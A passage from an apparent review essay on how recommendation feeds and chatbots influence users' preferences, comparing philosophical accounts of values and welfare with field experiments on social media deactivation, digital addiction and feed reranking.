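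Meta-preferences can change too. Ashton and Franklin argue that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, since a nearby fast-food restaurant may change what people want for lunch but not whether they want to be healthy. But they accept that a serious illness can change meta-preferences, and that a recommender could change a user's meta-preferences first and then the user's preferences, with apparent permission. They don't know how easy this would be. Alice's second assistant does something similar when it soothes her worries and so removes her objection to her own appetite.

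Appealing to preferences about meta-preferences raises the same problem again. A more promising answer, which Carroll and colleagues attribute to a 2001 theory by George, is that meta-preferences can still guide an assessment as long as they do not change together with first-order preferences. Researchers could test whether they do. If users who come to like fast clips also stop minding that they like them, their meta-preferences offer no independent check. Recording meta-preferences at the start would protect that record from the system's later influence, but always deferring to it would lock users into their initial meta-preferences, just as the initial-reward rule locks them into their initial preferences.

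### Constructive Alignment and limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran take it for granted that AI systems will change what people want, and ask how to govern the change. They describe preferences as having layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity, and values. In their proposal, a system tries to improve its estimate of a person's well-being over time, but only by policies that meet five conditions:

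- Inner coherence keeps conflict between the layers, added up over time, below a limit.
- Reflective endorsement keeps the person's dissatisfaction, looking back from the end of the period, below a limit.
- Bounded influence limits how far the system moves the person's preferences away from a baseline.
- Epistemic integrity requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind those preferences are not expected to grow.
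- Empowerment under uncertainty favours keeping the person's options open when the system is unsure what the person wants.

Kanwal and Tran call these conditions meta-preferences, but designers would set the limits, and users might not agree with them. The paper is a mathematical sketch without experiments, and it leaves open how to measure most of its quantities.

Some of the conditions are weak on their own. Reflective endorsement lets the final self judge, so the contented Alice would satisfy it. A feed could also produce inner coherence by weakening the higher layers of a person's preferences. If Ruth stops caring about the chair, her values no longer conflict with her wish to watch clips. The conditions work better together, because a limit on influence restricts how far a system can change the person who later endorses the result.

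Bounded influence has the most exact definition. At each step t, the system's influence is the distance d between the person's expected preferences with the system and with the baseline:

gap(t) = d(expected θₜ with the system, expected θₜ with the baseline)

The gaps over all steps must add up to no more than a budget B, and no single gap may exceed a cap, δ_max. The following invented example uses monthly steps, B = 5 and δ_max = 3.

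| Effect of the feed | Gaps over six months | Sum | Largest gap | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and lasting | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 6 | 1 | No |
| Large and brief | 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Slow and growing | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 | 10.5 | 3 | No |

The budget counts a lasting change again at every step, so any permanent shift from the baseline, however small, will exceed a fixed budget over a long enough period. Kanwal and Tran intend the cap on each step to limit the speed of change, but their formula limits the distance from the baseline. The cap treats the large, brief effect and the slow one alike, although the first reaches 3 in one month and the second takes six. Limiting how much the distance can grow from one step to the next would control speed, but it would not be enough by itself, since small steps can add up to a transformation, as they do in love.

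Comparing expected preferences also misses some influence. If a system were equally likely to push a person to either of two opposite extremes, the expected preference could still match the baseline, and the gap would be zero.

Education and therapy aim for the kind of lasting change that counts towards the limit. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an AI tutor with a human tutor instead of with no teaching. An AI tutor that inspires a love of mathematics as often as a human one would then have no gap, although one that did so much more often would again run into the limit. For addiction and similar cases, they accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate and that protecting a person's agency may require intervening. The limit can therefore allow good therapy only if somebody has already chosen a baseline that includes it. Choosing that baseline involves much of the judgement about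 which changes are good, because the distance is the same whether a person moves towards recovery or relapse.

Consent could help decide which changes in preference to allow. A patient who starts therapy to overcome a fear of leaving the house has asked for a large and lasting change, and a designer could raise the limit for that change alone. Ruth, who asked for help with a chair, never asked to start finding ten-minute videos slow. A strict limit that users could ask to relax would treat the two cases differently without requiring a full theory of good preferences. But the request would have to come before the influence, because a chatbot that has spent months agreeing with someone may also have shaped what that person asks for.

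## Values as policies that persist across choices

The scores people give do not distinguish Bob's conversion from Diana's nudge. Several philosophers and economists look for further evidence in what a person keeps seeking across many choices. On their accounts, one evening with the clips is weak evidence of what is good for Ruth, much weaker than the policies that shape her evenings over several months.

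### Choosing what to look for

In *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, Edelman (2021) answers the worry about paternalism by arguing that people know best how to live, but that their choices are not conclusive evidence of what they value. He wanted another source of evidence that kept the main advantages of revealed preference, such as covering every part of life and the trade-offs people really make.

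Edelman asks how people come to have the options they choose between, which economists usually take as given. When he makes a joke among colleagues, he picks it over silence and over a weaker joke, but he has jokes to choose between only because he had already decided to spend his attention looking for witty things to say. He calls this an attentional policy, a standing practice of looking for certain things in a certain kind of situation. A shopper who looks mainly at prices ends up choosing between different goods than one who looks mainly at how long things will last.

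Nobody can look for wit, tact, precision and calm all at once, so following one policy leaves less attention for others. Edelman takes this as a sign that the policies reflect real priorities. An interviewer can also check whether someone has a particular policy. Someone who looks for chances to be open with friends can describe several recent ones, including some they let pass, and knows when openness is out of place, such as when giving a stranger directions.

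### Means to an end and parts of a good life

Edelman uses three cases to show that not every attentional policy expresses a value. A driver watches the road to avoid a crash. An employee speaks carefully because the boss fires anyone who is imprecise. A third person decides to be more honest with friends and tells one of them about a struggle. The friendship now feels closer, the person finds it easier to think of what to say, and the friend has been unexpectedly helpful.

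The driver and the employee have made what Edelman calls an instrumental judgement, because they adopted their policies to get a result. The third person treats the benefits as evidence for a broader conclusion, that honesty is part of what makes a friendship good. Edelman calls this a constitutive judgement. Such a judgement also saves effort, because someone who has made it does not have to weigh the advantages and drawbacks of honesty in every conversation.

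An interviewer can find out which kind of judgement lies behind a policy by asking the person why it is wise. A few reasons that all concern one outcome suggest an instrumental judgement, while many loosely connected reasons suggest a constitutive one. The interviewer then asks the person to imagine that the policy no longer affected those benefits. For example, an employee who learned that careful speech had no effect on who got fired would happily think about something else. Edelman also asks whether people would count it as a gain if a clone could do the activity for them. Most drivers would let the clone watch the road, but few people would send it to confide in their friends. Divided attention also suggests an instrumental judgement, because someone who acts for a result keeps checking whether it is coming.

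Edelman reports that these signs almost always agree, though he gives no data. He calls the constitutive policies "values", in the everyday sense of things that feel right and meaningful to do. His definition excludes political causes and views about how everyone should behave.

The clone question is useful for assessing chatbots because they can do some of what a clone would do. Suppose Ruth's chatbot plans every step of the repair. If she just wants a chair to sit on, this helps her. But if working out how the joints fit together is part of what she values in restoring furniture, the chatbot has taken over something she would have kept for herself. Raibley and Tiberius also make the person's own activity central. The University of Kansas's *New philosophical theory of personal well-being introduced in latest 'Oxford Handbook'* describes a theory in which the basic element of well-being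 is having values and realising them through one's own agency.

### Which choices count

Edelman applies the distinction to Janet, who takes a job at an invented company called Soulcrushingjobs.com. She says it is the only way her children can eat, and that she believes in taking responsibility for her family. An interviewer would first check that taking responsibility is one of her values, and then ask what options she considered. She would have found a wider variety of options if she was looking for ways to take responsibility than if she was looking for any job that would feed her family.

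In the first case, Janet's values guided her search, and the job is a meaningful choice. In the second, Edelman thinks she has shown no preference for the company and, if anything, prefers a situation where she could choose by her values. He proposes that welfare calculations and recommenders count only meaningful choices, so that companies gain nothing by forcing people into choices.

Discarding the other choices would be a mistake. Janet ranks this job above hunger, and a government that closed the company because nobody had meaningfully chosen it would harm her family. Edelman also suggests asking people like Janet whether they wish their situation had been different. Their choices would then count as evidence about the options they had. He isn't sure how to include this in a welfare calculation.

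The following invented log covers seven evenings on which Ruth could have either worked on the chair or watched clips.

| Evening | What she did | What she was looking for | Meaningful choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clips | Nothing; the app was already open | No |
| 2 | Clips | A way to stay awake until a delivery came | No |
| 3 | Chair | Slow work that she could do carefully | Yes |
| 4 | Clips, on a call with her sister | Things the two of them would laugh at | Yes |
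| 5 | Clips | Anything that took no effort after work | No |
| 6 | Chair | Slow work that she could do carefully | Yes |
| 7 | Chair | A way to clear the hallway before her landlord's visit | No |

Over the whole log, Ruth chose clips on four evenings and the chair on three. Among the meaningful choices, she chose the chair twice and clips once. The restriction drops one evening with the chair and keeps one with clips, so it does not simply favour worthy activities. But it does depend on a view of welfare. A hedonist would object to dropping the fifth evening if Ruth was tired and enjoyed resting.

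Each entry in the last column would require an interview. Edelman says he is not offering his interviews as a way to collect data at the scale that welfare calculations or recommenders need. He also concedes that his evidence requires people to be more introspective and articulate than a recorded choice does, and is much harder to verify. The appendix to his draft has only the note "to be done" where a sample interview would go.

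### Ranking by choices that never conflict

Counting evenings is only one way to get a ranking from a log. The economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, use a stricter rule that makes no claim about what a person truly prefers. They first mark out the choice situations from which an assessor will take guidance, which they call the welfare-relevant domain. Within that domain,

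x P* y if the person never chooses y when x is available.

The rule ranks x above y when the person has unambiguously chosen x over y. If the person sometimes chooses each when both are available, the rule does not rank them.

Ruth's full log contains evenings of both kinds, so it gives no ranking of the chair and the clips. Counting only meaningful choices does not settle the ranking, because she chose clips on the fourth evening. But her sister was on the phone that evening, and the assessor has to decide whether that made it a different option. Bernheim and Rangel suggest treating a feature as part of the option if it would stay the same when someone else made the choice on her behalf, as the colour of a car would. The moment at which a person decides would change, so it belongs to the circumstances of the choice, which they call ancillary conditions. The sister's company passes this test.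 If "clips with her sister" is a separate option, the meaningful choices rank it first, the chair second and clips alone last. Seven evenings cannot establish this ranking, since the rule also covers what Ruth would choose in situations that have not come up, but a single contrary choice could overturn part of it.

When someone makes a choice within the domain, the rule never ranks another available option above the one chosen. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other rule with this property settles fewer comparisons. They also prove that the ranking never runs in a circle, provided the domain includes a choice from every finite set of options. Suppose someone picks a over b, b over c, and c over a, but picks a when all three are available. The three-way choice breaks the circle, because c no longer beats a every time both are available. If an assessor dropped that choice as not meaningful,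 the circle would return and every option would rank below another. Edelman's restriction could cause this problem, because people may never make a meaningful choice from some sets of options.

Bernheim and Rangel would also exclude fewer choices than Edelman. They would exclude a choice mainly when the person misperceived the options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of cars because they look only to the left, which is not evidence that they wanted to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel argue that cues associated with an addictive drug similarly disrupt the brain's forecasts of reward, so choices made around those cues are a poor guide. An assessor following this approach might drop Ruth's choice on the first evening if the open app had made her forget about the chair. The assessor would keep her choice on the fifth, because she knew about the chair and was too tired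 to work on it. The chair and the clips would then remain unranked.

A simpler refinement would follow what a person usually chooses and ignore the exceptions. Bernheim and Rangel object that there are many ways to count how often a situation occurs, and they can give different answers. They also object that people may choose best in a rare situation, for instance if they understand the options only when someone presents them in a particular way. Both objections apply to a log of feed use. The company decides how many times a day the app prompts Ruth to watch, and the one evening when she thought about how to spend the summer may be better evidence than fifty when she didn't.

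### Plans that last and values that succeed

The philosopher Michael Bratman gives a reason to care about persistence itself. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman, 2017), he describes people as planners who settle some questions in advance and let those decisions shape later ones. Someone who plans to restore a chair has to decide which glue to buy and can't give away the clamps. People also have general policies, including some about how much weight to give a consideration. For example, Ruth might decide that feeling a little tired will not count as a reason to skip the workshop.

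On Bratman's account, governing one's own life over time requires choices that each reflect one's values and that are connected by plans that refer to one another. He uses Sartre's example of a young man torn between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. Suppose the young man decides to stay and later changes his mind, though he still cannot say that either value outweighs the other. Each decision reflects something he cares about, but he governs his life over time less fully by switching than he would have by keeping to his first plan.

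Persistence is not always good on this view. Someone who keeps to a plan despite conclusive reason to change it is being stubborn. A person can also change a detail while keeping the larger plan, like a law student who moves from criminal law to torts. Bratman also distinguishes governing oneself from managing oneself. Ulysses got past the sirens by having himself tied to the mast, but he did not govern himself while they sang. An app that locks Ruth's phone at nine might help her manage herself in a similar way. Self-governance also differs from welfare, since a person could faithfully carry out a plan that makes them miserable.

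Valerie Tiberius's value-fulfilment theory connects welfare to lasting commitments. According to *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, people's lives go well to the extent that they succeed by the standards of what they value, while still thinking that those standards matter. People value something when they have a coordinated pattern of emotions and motivations towards it and see it as relevant to how their lives are going. A parent who values being one plans time with their child, enjoys that time, and is disappointed to miss the child's ballet recital.

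Tiberius's theory adds a requirement that Edelman's account lacks, which is success by the value's own standards. A meaningful choice shows that a value guided Ruth, but not that she succeeded by its standards. If she works on the chair for months with bad advice from a flattering chatbot, her decision to work on it each evening may be a meaningful choice, and the joints may still fail. She might even think she has succeeded, since Tiberius's theory allows people to fail to fulfil a value without knowing it.

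How well a person's values fit together also matters in this theory. In one of Tiberius's examples, Bob values both work and family, and would probably do worse by his own standards if he gave up either for the other. A person with anorexia may value thinness above everything, but that value undermines health and even life, which they need to fulfil their other values. The best life for someone therefore fulfils values that suit them and can be realised together, even if that leaves out some they now have.

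It is hard to decide which values suit a person. *A psychological-enriched version of Tiberius' value-fulfillment theory of wellbeing* (Fabian, 2023) describes appropriate values as those that suit a person's emotions, motivation and thinking. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment*, finds some ambiguity in how the theory treats conflicts between feelings and value judgements. If Ruth says that restoring furniture matters to her but dreads the workshop, the value may be wrong for her, or she may not fully hold it.

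### Thick models of value

Later work applies similar ideas to AI. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a system that learns only the preferences misses what produced them. They criticise a standard model in machine learning, which assumes that people choose better options more often but make random errors:

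probability of a choice ∝ exp(β × expected utility)

The number β controls how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is 1 and Ruth picks clips over the chair on 80% of evenings, the model puts the clips ahead by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 units of utility. Another thousand evenings at the same rate would only make this estimate more precise. Random errors average out over a long record, but systematic errors persist, and the model treats any persistent pattern as a preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that favouring simpler explanations does not solve this problem. Even the absurd hypothesis that people try to frustrate their own preferences can fit the same behaviour.

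*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes "thick models of value." Where a thin model records only that someone ranks career above relationships, a thick one also represents whether this reflects ambition or pressure from others, and how the person justifies it. Thick models are meant to separate values from fads and addictions, represent shared norms, and guide decisions in new situations. The paper argues that plain text is not enough either, because an instruction such as "be helpful" does not settle whether to give a student the answers to a take-home exam.

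The proposal restricts what can count as a value without listing which values people should hold. A model might include only considerations that are part of living well, or only those that people use to justify real decisions. It might test whether considerations hold up across many people and situations, as honesty does. It might also count a new value only if it improves on an old one from the person's own point of view, for example by correcting an omission.

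Moral Graph Elicitation is an existing method that uses attentional policies. A language model interviews people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. To get past slogans like "pro-choice" and "pro-life", it asks them to reflect on what they would attend to. Automated interviews make Edelman's approach more practical than it was in 2021, but he and his co-authors describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

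They also argue that economists who exclude some choices rely on outside norms, since a set of preferences doesn't determine which conditions should disqualify a choice. The criticism applies to Bernheim and Rangel's welfare-relevant domain, though their usual reason for excluding a choice, that the person misperceived the options, is fairly uncontroversial. It also applies to thick models. The team lists "acquiring wealth" as merely instrumental, but someone who built up a family business might regard it as part of a good life. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) recommends treating values as products of particular social and cultural settings, which would make any standard interview harder to design.

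### When a pattern persists for other reasons

Even a lasting pattern of attention may not express a value, because habit can also produce such a pattern. Owens (2017), in *Habitual Agency*, compares a policy of running every lunchtime with a habit of walking every day. If someone runs in order to live longer and then learns that running is likely to cause a seizure, the policy no longer makes sense. The walker went out on Monday for the sunshine, on Tuesday for a break from work and on Wednesday to get away from a family row. By Friday the walk was a habit, and losing any one of these reasons would not undermine it.

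This weakens one of Edelman's tests. He asks whether people would continue if the benefits they named disappeared, and treats a yes as a sign of a value, but a habit can also survive the loss of its benefits. His other questions are better at telling habits from values. If Ruth opens the app whenever she waits for the kettle, she probably can't list other options she considered, and she wouldn't mind if a clone opened it instead. Owens also warns against dismissing habits. A woman who tells an author what she really thought of his book, even though she sees no good in it, may be acting from a habit of truthfulness that is worth having for its own sake.

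Constraint is easier to detect when the person is aware of it, as Janet is, because an assessor can ask what she would do with more money or time. It is harder to detect when people have adjusted to their situation and no longer feel constrained. The philosopher Jon Elster discussed such adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Martha Nussbaum used the idea to explain why some women living in severe deprivation report little dissatisfaction, and argued for judging their lives by what they are able to do and be.

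An adapted value could pass all of Edelman's tests. Someone who has never had anyone to rely on might come to value needing no help. She notices chances to manage alone, has many reasons for taking them, and would not hand them to a clone. One response is to give her better options and see whether she still values managing alone, though that may take years to change. Another is to ask, as Tiberius would, whether this value undermines other things she values, such as friendship. An objective-list theorist could say that a life without close relationships lacks something good, whatever she thinks of it.

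Overriding someone's values is hard to justify. Tiberius notes that succeeding even at an unsuitable goal usually brings some pleasure and satisfaction, and that interference can destroy trust. She would discount a person's values only if they are truly harmful, the person could change, the helper has the right relationship with that person, and the helper is well placed to judge all this. A close friend may meet those conditions. The company behind a feed rarely will, even if it has correctly identified an adapted value, because few users know it or trust it in the way the right relationship requires.

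The system can also produce the pattern in a user's choices. Edelman's evidence comes from how people assemble their options, but on a feed the ranking selects most of them. Asking Ruth what she was looking for when the 40th clip started would probably reveal nothing, so an interviewer would do better to ask about her searches, her subscriptions and her decision to open the app. Chatbots raise a further difficulty, since Edelman and colleagues warn that after a long exchange it is hard to tell what users would have said for themselves from suggestions they merely accepted. If a chatbot spent months praising Ruth's eye for colour, she might start looking for striking finishes and sincerely regard this as part of who she is.

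Her interview would then correctly describe what she values in June but wouldn't show how she came to value it. Finding that out requires a baseline, and even a value that a chatbot created may be a good one. It helps somewhat to ask whether the change is an improvement from the person's own point of view. If Ruth used to look for quick results and now looks for sound joints because a stool collapsed under her, she can say what her earlier policy overlooked. If she has only stopped noticing slow work, she probably can't. But a chatbot could give her a plausible explanation, so a record of what she was looking for in January would help.

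### Values that seldom lead to action

The opposite error is to conclude that a person who rarely acts on a value does not hold it. In *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics*, DesRoches considers Joe, who is committed to his health and chooses between cake and fruit on 100 occasions. Each time, he prefers to have cake now and fruit on all the other occasions. If he acts on that preference every time, he eats 100 slices of cake, although he always prefers 100 pieces of fruit to 100 slices of cake. A record of his choices would then not show his commitment to his health.

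DesRoches finds the value in the plan Joe would endorse for the whole series of choices. Such a plan leaves room for exceptions, so one slice of cake in 100 does not count against a commitment to health, and there may be no exact number of slices that would. Joe may also make an exception at a wedding because he values spontaneity, or reconsider and drop the commitment. DesRoches treats success in following the plan as evidence that Joe is better off, but does not claim that well-being consists in that success.

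Infante and colleagues argue that there may be no single fact about what Joe truly prefers, because he judges differently in front of the cake and in front of a mirror. DesRoches replies that a value commitment stays relatively fixed across such settings. This is plausible for people who have one, and he accepts that his account does not apply to everyone. An assessor would still have to find out who has such a commitment when people's choices do not show it.

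Edelman's focus on attention helps with that problem, because people can notice an option and turn it down. Suppose Ruth has not touched the chair since April. If she still pictures the next step when she passes the workshop, and still stops to look at joints in other people's furniture, she probably still values the work. If she no longer notices these things, she may have stopped valuing it.

In the first case, the idle chair is a loss under the value-fulfilment theory, because something that matters to her is unfulfilled. The psychological evidence is consistent with this. According to *Value Fulfillment and Well-Being*, studies have found only weak and inconsistent links between people's well-being and how important they say their values are, but stronger links between well-being and acting on those values. Causation may run in both directions, since people who feel well may also find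 it easier to do what matters to them.

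## Field experiments on social media and recommendation feeds

Heavy social media use may make people feel worse, or people who already feel bad may use it more. Statistical adjustment does not reliably separate the two explanations. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, ran a large experiment and then applied the usual non-experimental methods to their data, comparing users with similar backgrounds and, separately, following the same users over time. Both methods gave estimates that differed from the experimental results in unpredictable directions, and some had the wrong sign.

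In an experiment, researchers avoid this problem by assigning people to groups at random, so that on average the groups differ only in what the researchers changed. The experiment also provides the baseline missing from Ruth's log.

### The effect of stopping

In a deactivation experiment, researchers recruit users who would leave a platform if paid, pay a random selection of them to do so, and later ask everyone the same questions. The difference between the groups estimates how leaving affects people who would accept that payment, when nearly everyone they know stays on the platform. The estimate does not cover people who would refuse the payment, who may get more out of the platform.

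Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, used this design on Facebook in the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. About 1.9 million people saw the advertisements, 2,897 were randomised, and the well-being estimate uses data from 1,637 of them. People who left Facebook spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. They knew less about the news and became less politically polarised. Their subjective well-being rose slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations. A hedonist would count that as a gain, while an objective-list theorist who values knowledge would also count their poorer knowledge of the news as a loss.

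Participants' later choices were consistent with these reports. After the trial, people who had left Facebook used it much less than the control group and put a lower money value on it. Economists measure this value by finding out how much people would need to be paid to stay off a platform, then add up the values to estimate what the platform is worth to its users. Allcott and colleagues conclude that these estimates may be too high. People may have overestimated how much they would miss Facebook. But a month away may also have weakened their habit of using it, in which case the lower value reflects a change in preferences as well as a better forecast.

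The 2025 paper covers two much larger trials, one on Facebook and one on Instagram, run in the six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election. Meta, which owns both platforms, placed invitations at the top of users' feeds. The main analysis included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who normally spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. A randomly chosen 27% could earn $150 by staying away for all six weeks, and the rest could earn $25 by staying away for the first week, so the comparison measures the effect of five additional weeks away. Because everyone agreed to leave for a while, the two groups had similar ideas about the study, and their answers were less likely to differ because of what they thought the researchers wanted.

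On a typical day, 15% to 20% of the people paid to stay away for longer used the platform anyway, compared with about 90% of the control group. The researchers allowed for this by scoring each person's compliance:

compliance = 1 − (share of days the person used the platform ÷ average share in the control group)

If the control group used Facebook on an average of 90% of days, someone who used it on 18% of days has a compliance score of 0.8. The larger payment raised Facebook compliance by 0.87 on average, so a difference of about 0.052 standard deviations between the groups implies an effect of 0.060 standard deviations (0.052 / 0.87) for people who stayed off Facebook completely.

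The outcome was an index of how often people had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks. Deactivating Facebook improved it by 0.060 standard deviations, and deactivating Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Facebook effect would move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd, and is roughly a fifth of the average effect of psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy. The Instagram result missed the team's threshold for statistical significance after they adjusted for the many outcomes they tested. Facebook users over 35 and women aged 18 to 24 on Instagram seemed to benefit most, but the team had not planned those comparisons in advance.

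These effects are smaller than earlier experiments suggested. Seven previous experiments found an average improvement of 0.11, and the largest estimate, 0.47, came from a study of only 140 people.

Tracking software on some participants' phones recorded their app use. People who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but reduced their total app use by only 9 minutes. Those who left Instagram moved all of the 20 minutes they saved to other apps. The 2018 participants had reported a larger shift towards life offline, so the self-reports and the phone records differ. The 2020 trials mostly compare Facebook or Instagram with other apps, so Ruth could learn little from them about the benefit of swapping her clips for an evening in the workshop.

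Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study. The researchers weighted their results to match the platforms' users on race, political party, education and how much they used the platform, but volunteers may also differ from other users in ways that nobody recorded.

### Habit and self-control

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) set out to measure how much people would rather cut from their ordinary use, which experiments where people quit completely do not show. They define addiction as a combination of habit formation, where use today raises later demand, and self-control problems, where people use more in the moment than they would have chosen in advance.

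In 2020, a study recorded the screen time of about 2,000 American adults through an app installed on their Android phones. It covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, on which participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day.

To test for habit formation, the researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use during a three-week period, and told them about the payments three weeks ahead. Without habit formation, use should return to normal once the payments stop.

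| Three-week period | Difference from control group (minutes a day) |
|---|---|
| Payment announced but not yet available | −5 |
| Payment available | −56 |
| First period after payment ended | −19 |
| Second period after payment ended | −12 |

Use stayed lower for at least six weeks after the payments ended, which is strong evidence of habit. Participants had predicted this quite accurately. Cutting down before the payments began would have weakened the habit and made the money easier to earn, but they hardly did so. Their early reduction was only 12% of what the team's model predicts for people who fully account for habit in their decisions.

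To test self-control, the researchers gave another randomly chosen group a tool for setting daily limits on each app, which took effect the next day. People who can stop whenever they want would have little use for such a tool. Nobody was paid to use it, but 89% of the group set a limit tight enough to restrict their usual use, and 78% still had one in the last three weeks of the trial. The group's use fell by an average of 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. They were also willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks.

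Some participants may have set limits because the surveys guided them through the process, and the team expects the tool would have had less effect without this guidance. But nine weeks after the last compulsory guided session, the limits were still cutting use by 19 minutes a day, so politeness towards the researchers probably doesn't explain most of the effect. A larger qualification is that about half the time saved went to other apps on the phone.

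People in the control group repeatedly underestimated how much they would use the six apps, by about 6 minutes a day, even though the researchers had just told them their recent average and offered a reward for accuracy. The error is only 4%, which gives some support to the session model's assumption that people roughly foresee how long they will stay.

Habit and weak self-control reinforce each other, because unwanted use today leads to more use later. The trial's payments cut use by 56 minutes, and use stayed lower by 34% of that amount in the next period and 21% in the one after. As a rough estimate, if the effect keeps fading at that rate, each minute cut in one period removes about 0.9 more minutes from later periods. A lasting direct cut of 22 minutes would then grow to about 42. The team's full model attributes 48 minutes, or 31% of all use of the six apps, to self-control problems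 amplified by habit.

The 31% estimate depends on assumptions about how demand responds to habit and how habits fade, though most of the alternatives the team tried gave larger effects. It is also an average, and participants varied widely. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later review of the same trial, attributes less than 10 minutes of use a day to self-control problems for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The data come from adults in the first months of the pandemic, before short video spread across the platforms, so today's figure could be higher or lower.

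The experiment measured both what people chose and what they reported, and the two mostly agreed. Both the payments and the limits reduced signs of addiction, such as losing sleep or using the phone for longer than intended. The payments raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better and were less easily distracted. Happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not change measurably. The limits raised the index by 0.04 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

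People can overuse a product and still be better off with it. Ruth, for example, could wish she watched a third less and still value the rest. The 2026 review estimates that self-control problems cost American social media users $4.62 each over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year in total. It also cites estimates that a single platform benefits its American users by between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year.

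Habit formation can reflect learning, so it doesn't by itself show that people are worse off. Someone who has found good furniture makers through a feed has more reason to open it next month. Allcott and colleagues propose asking whether a feature makes people want to allow themselves more use in future or to restrict it, since both kinds of feature can increase time spent.

### Platforms that users would rather not have

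The usual way to value a platform is to find out how much money one person would need to leave it while everyone else stays. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, argue that this gives the wrong answer when other people's use of the platform makes non-users worse off. Suppose Ruth values a month under three arrangements as follows (the numbers are invented).

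| Arrangement | Value of the month to Ruth |
|---|---|
| Ruth and her friends all use Instagram | $10 |
| Only Ruth leaves | −$30 |
| Everyone leaves, including Ruth | $25 |

Ruth would need to be paid $40 to leave Instagram by herself, because she would miss the plans her friends make there. Under the standard method, Instagram's benefit to her is therefore $40. But she would pay up to $15 for everyone to leave, herself included, so most of the $40 reflects how unpleasant it would be to be the only one missing.

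Bursztyn and colleagues ran experiments on TikTok and Instagram with college students, attaching real incentives to their answers. Both platforms had positive value on the standard measure but negative value after accounting for the effect on non-users. The researchers call this a product market trap, in which active users would prefer that the platform not exist. People in such a trap use the product daily and demand a good price to leave, though by their own valuation they would be better off if it disappeared.

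The experiments measured valuations, not how students felt after the platforms had gone. Students may misjudge life without the platforms, as Facebook users may have done in 2018. They also live among people their own age who use the same few apps, so they may miss out on more by being absent than most adults would. Still, the result is a reason to think that deactivation trials could understate what users would gain from leaving together, because a person who leaves alone escapes the feed but misses whatever friends are still doing on it.

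### Changing the ranking and keeping the access

A 2025 study of Twitter by Milli and co-authors compared political posts chosen for engagement with posts chosen according to users' stated preferences. Anwar and colleagues' summary of the study says that users were more satisfied with the posts chosen by stated preference and felt fewer negative emotions, and that the posts chosen for engagement included more antisocial content. A platform would therefore choose a different feed if it went by users' reports rather than their engagement. However, users were reporting on particular posts, so their answers don't show how they would feel after weeks with the other ranking.

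Recommenders that rely on stated preferences also need users to state them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, note that people rarely use existing controls such as "see less often" buttons. They built a recommender that accepts requests in ordinary language and tested it with 19 users of a film website, who felt more in control and more satisfied, with no loss of engagement. The test was too small and brief to show whether people would keep writing such requests or benefit from them over time.

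Most ranking trials lasting weeks have measured political outcomes. In several studies with Meta around the 2020 US election, academics gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did find effects when they randomly assigned active American users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and made users' political opinions more conservative. This is evidence that the algorithmic feed influenced users relative to the chronological one, but it does not show whether the new opinions left anyone better off.

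Researchers can also change a feed without the company's help. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes a trial, published in 2025, in which Piccardi and co-authors reordered the feeds of 1,256 American users of X. Moving polarising posts down for ten days warmed people's feelings towards the other party, relative to their own, by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

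Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, extended the technique to Facebook, Reddit and X, and ran it for six months around the 2024 US election. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the top 30 to 50 posts in each feed and sent them to a server, which rearranged, removed or added posts before the user saw anything. The 9,386 participants had either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives:

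- One moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- One did the same and also moved down insults and expressions of outrage.
- One replaced political posts with others that contradicted stereotypes of the two parties.
- One replaced them with political posts that a language model expected both sides to find valuable.
- One added news from 95 credible sources with a range of political views.

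Taken together, the five rankings narrowed the gap in people's feelings about the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. That gap has been widening by about 0.6 degrees a year. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and their well-being did not detectably change.

A company looking only at time spent on X would have counted the new rankings as a small improvement for users, but users' own reports suggest that their experience got worse. Neither measure captures the main benefit, less hostility between groups, which may matter more to society than to the individual user.

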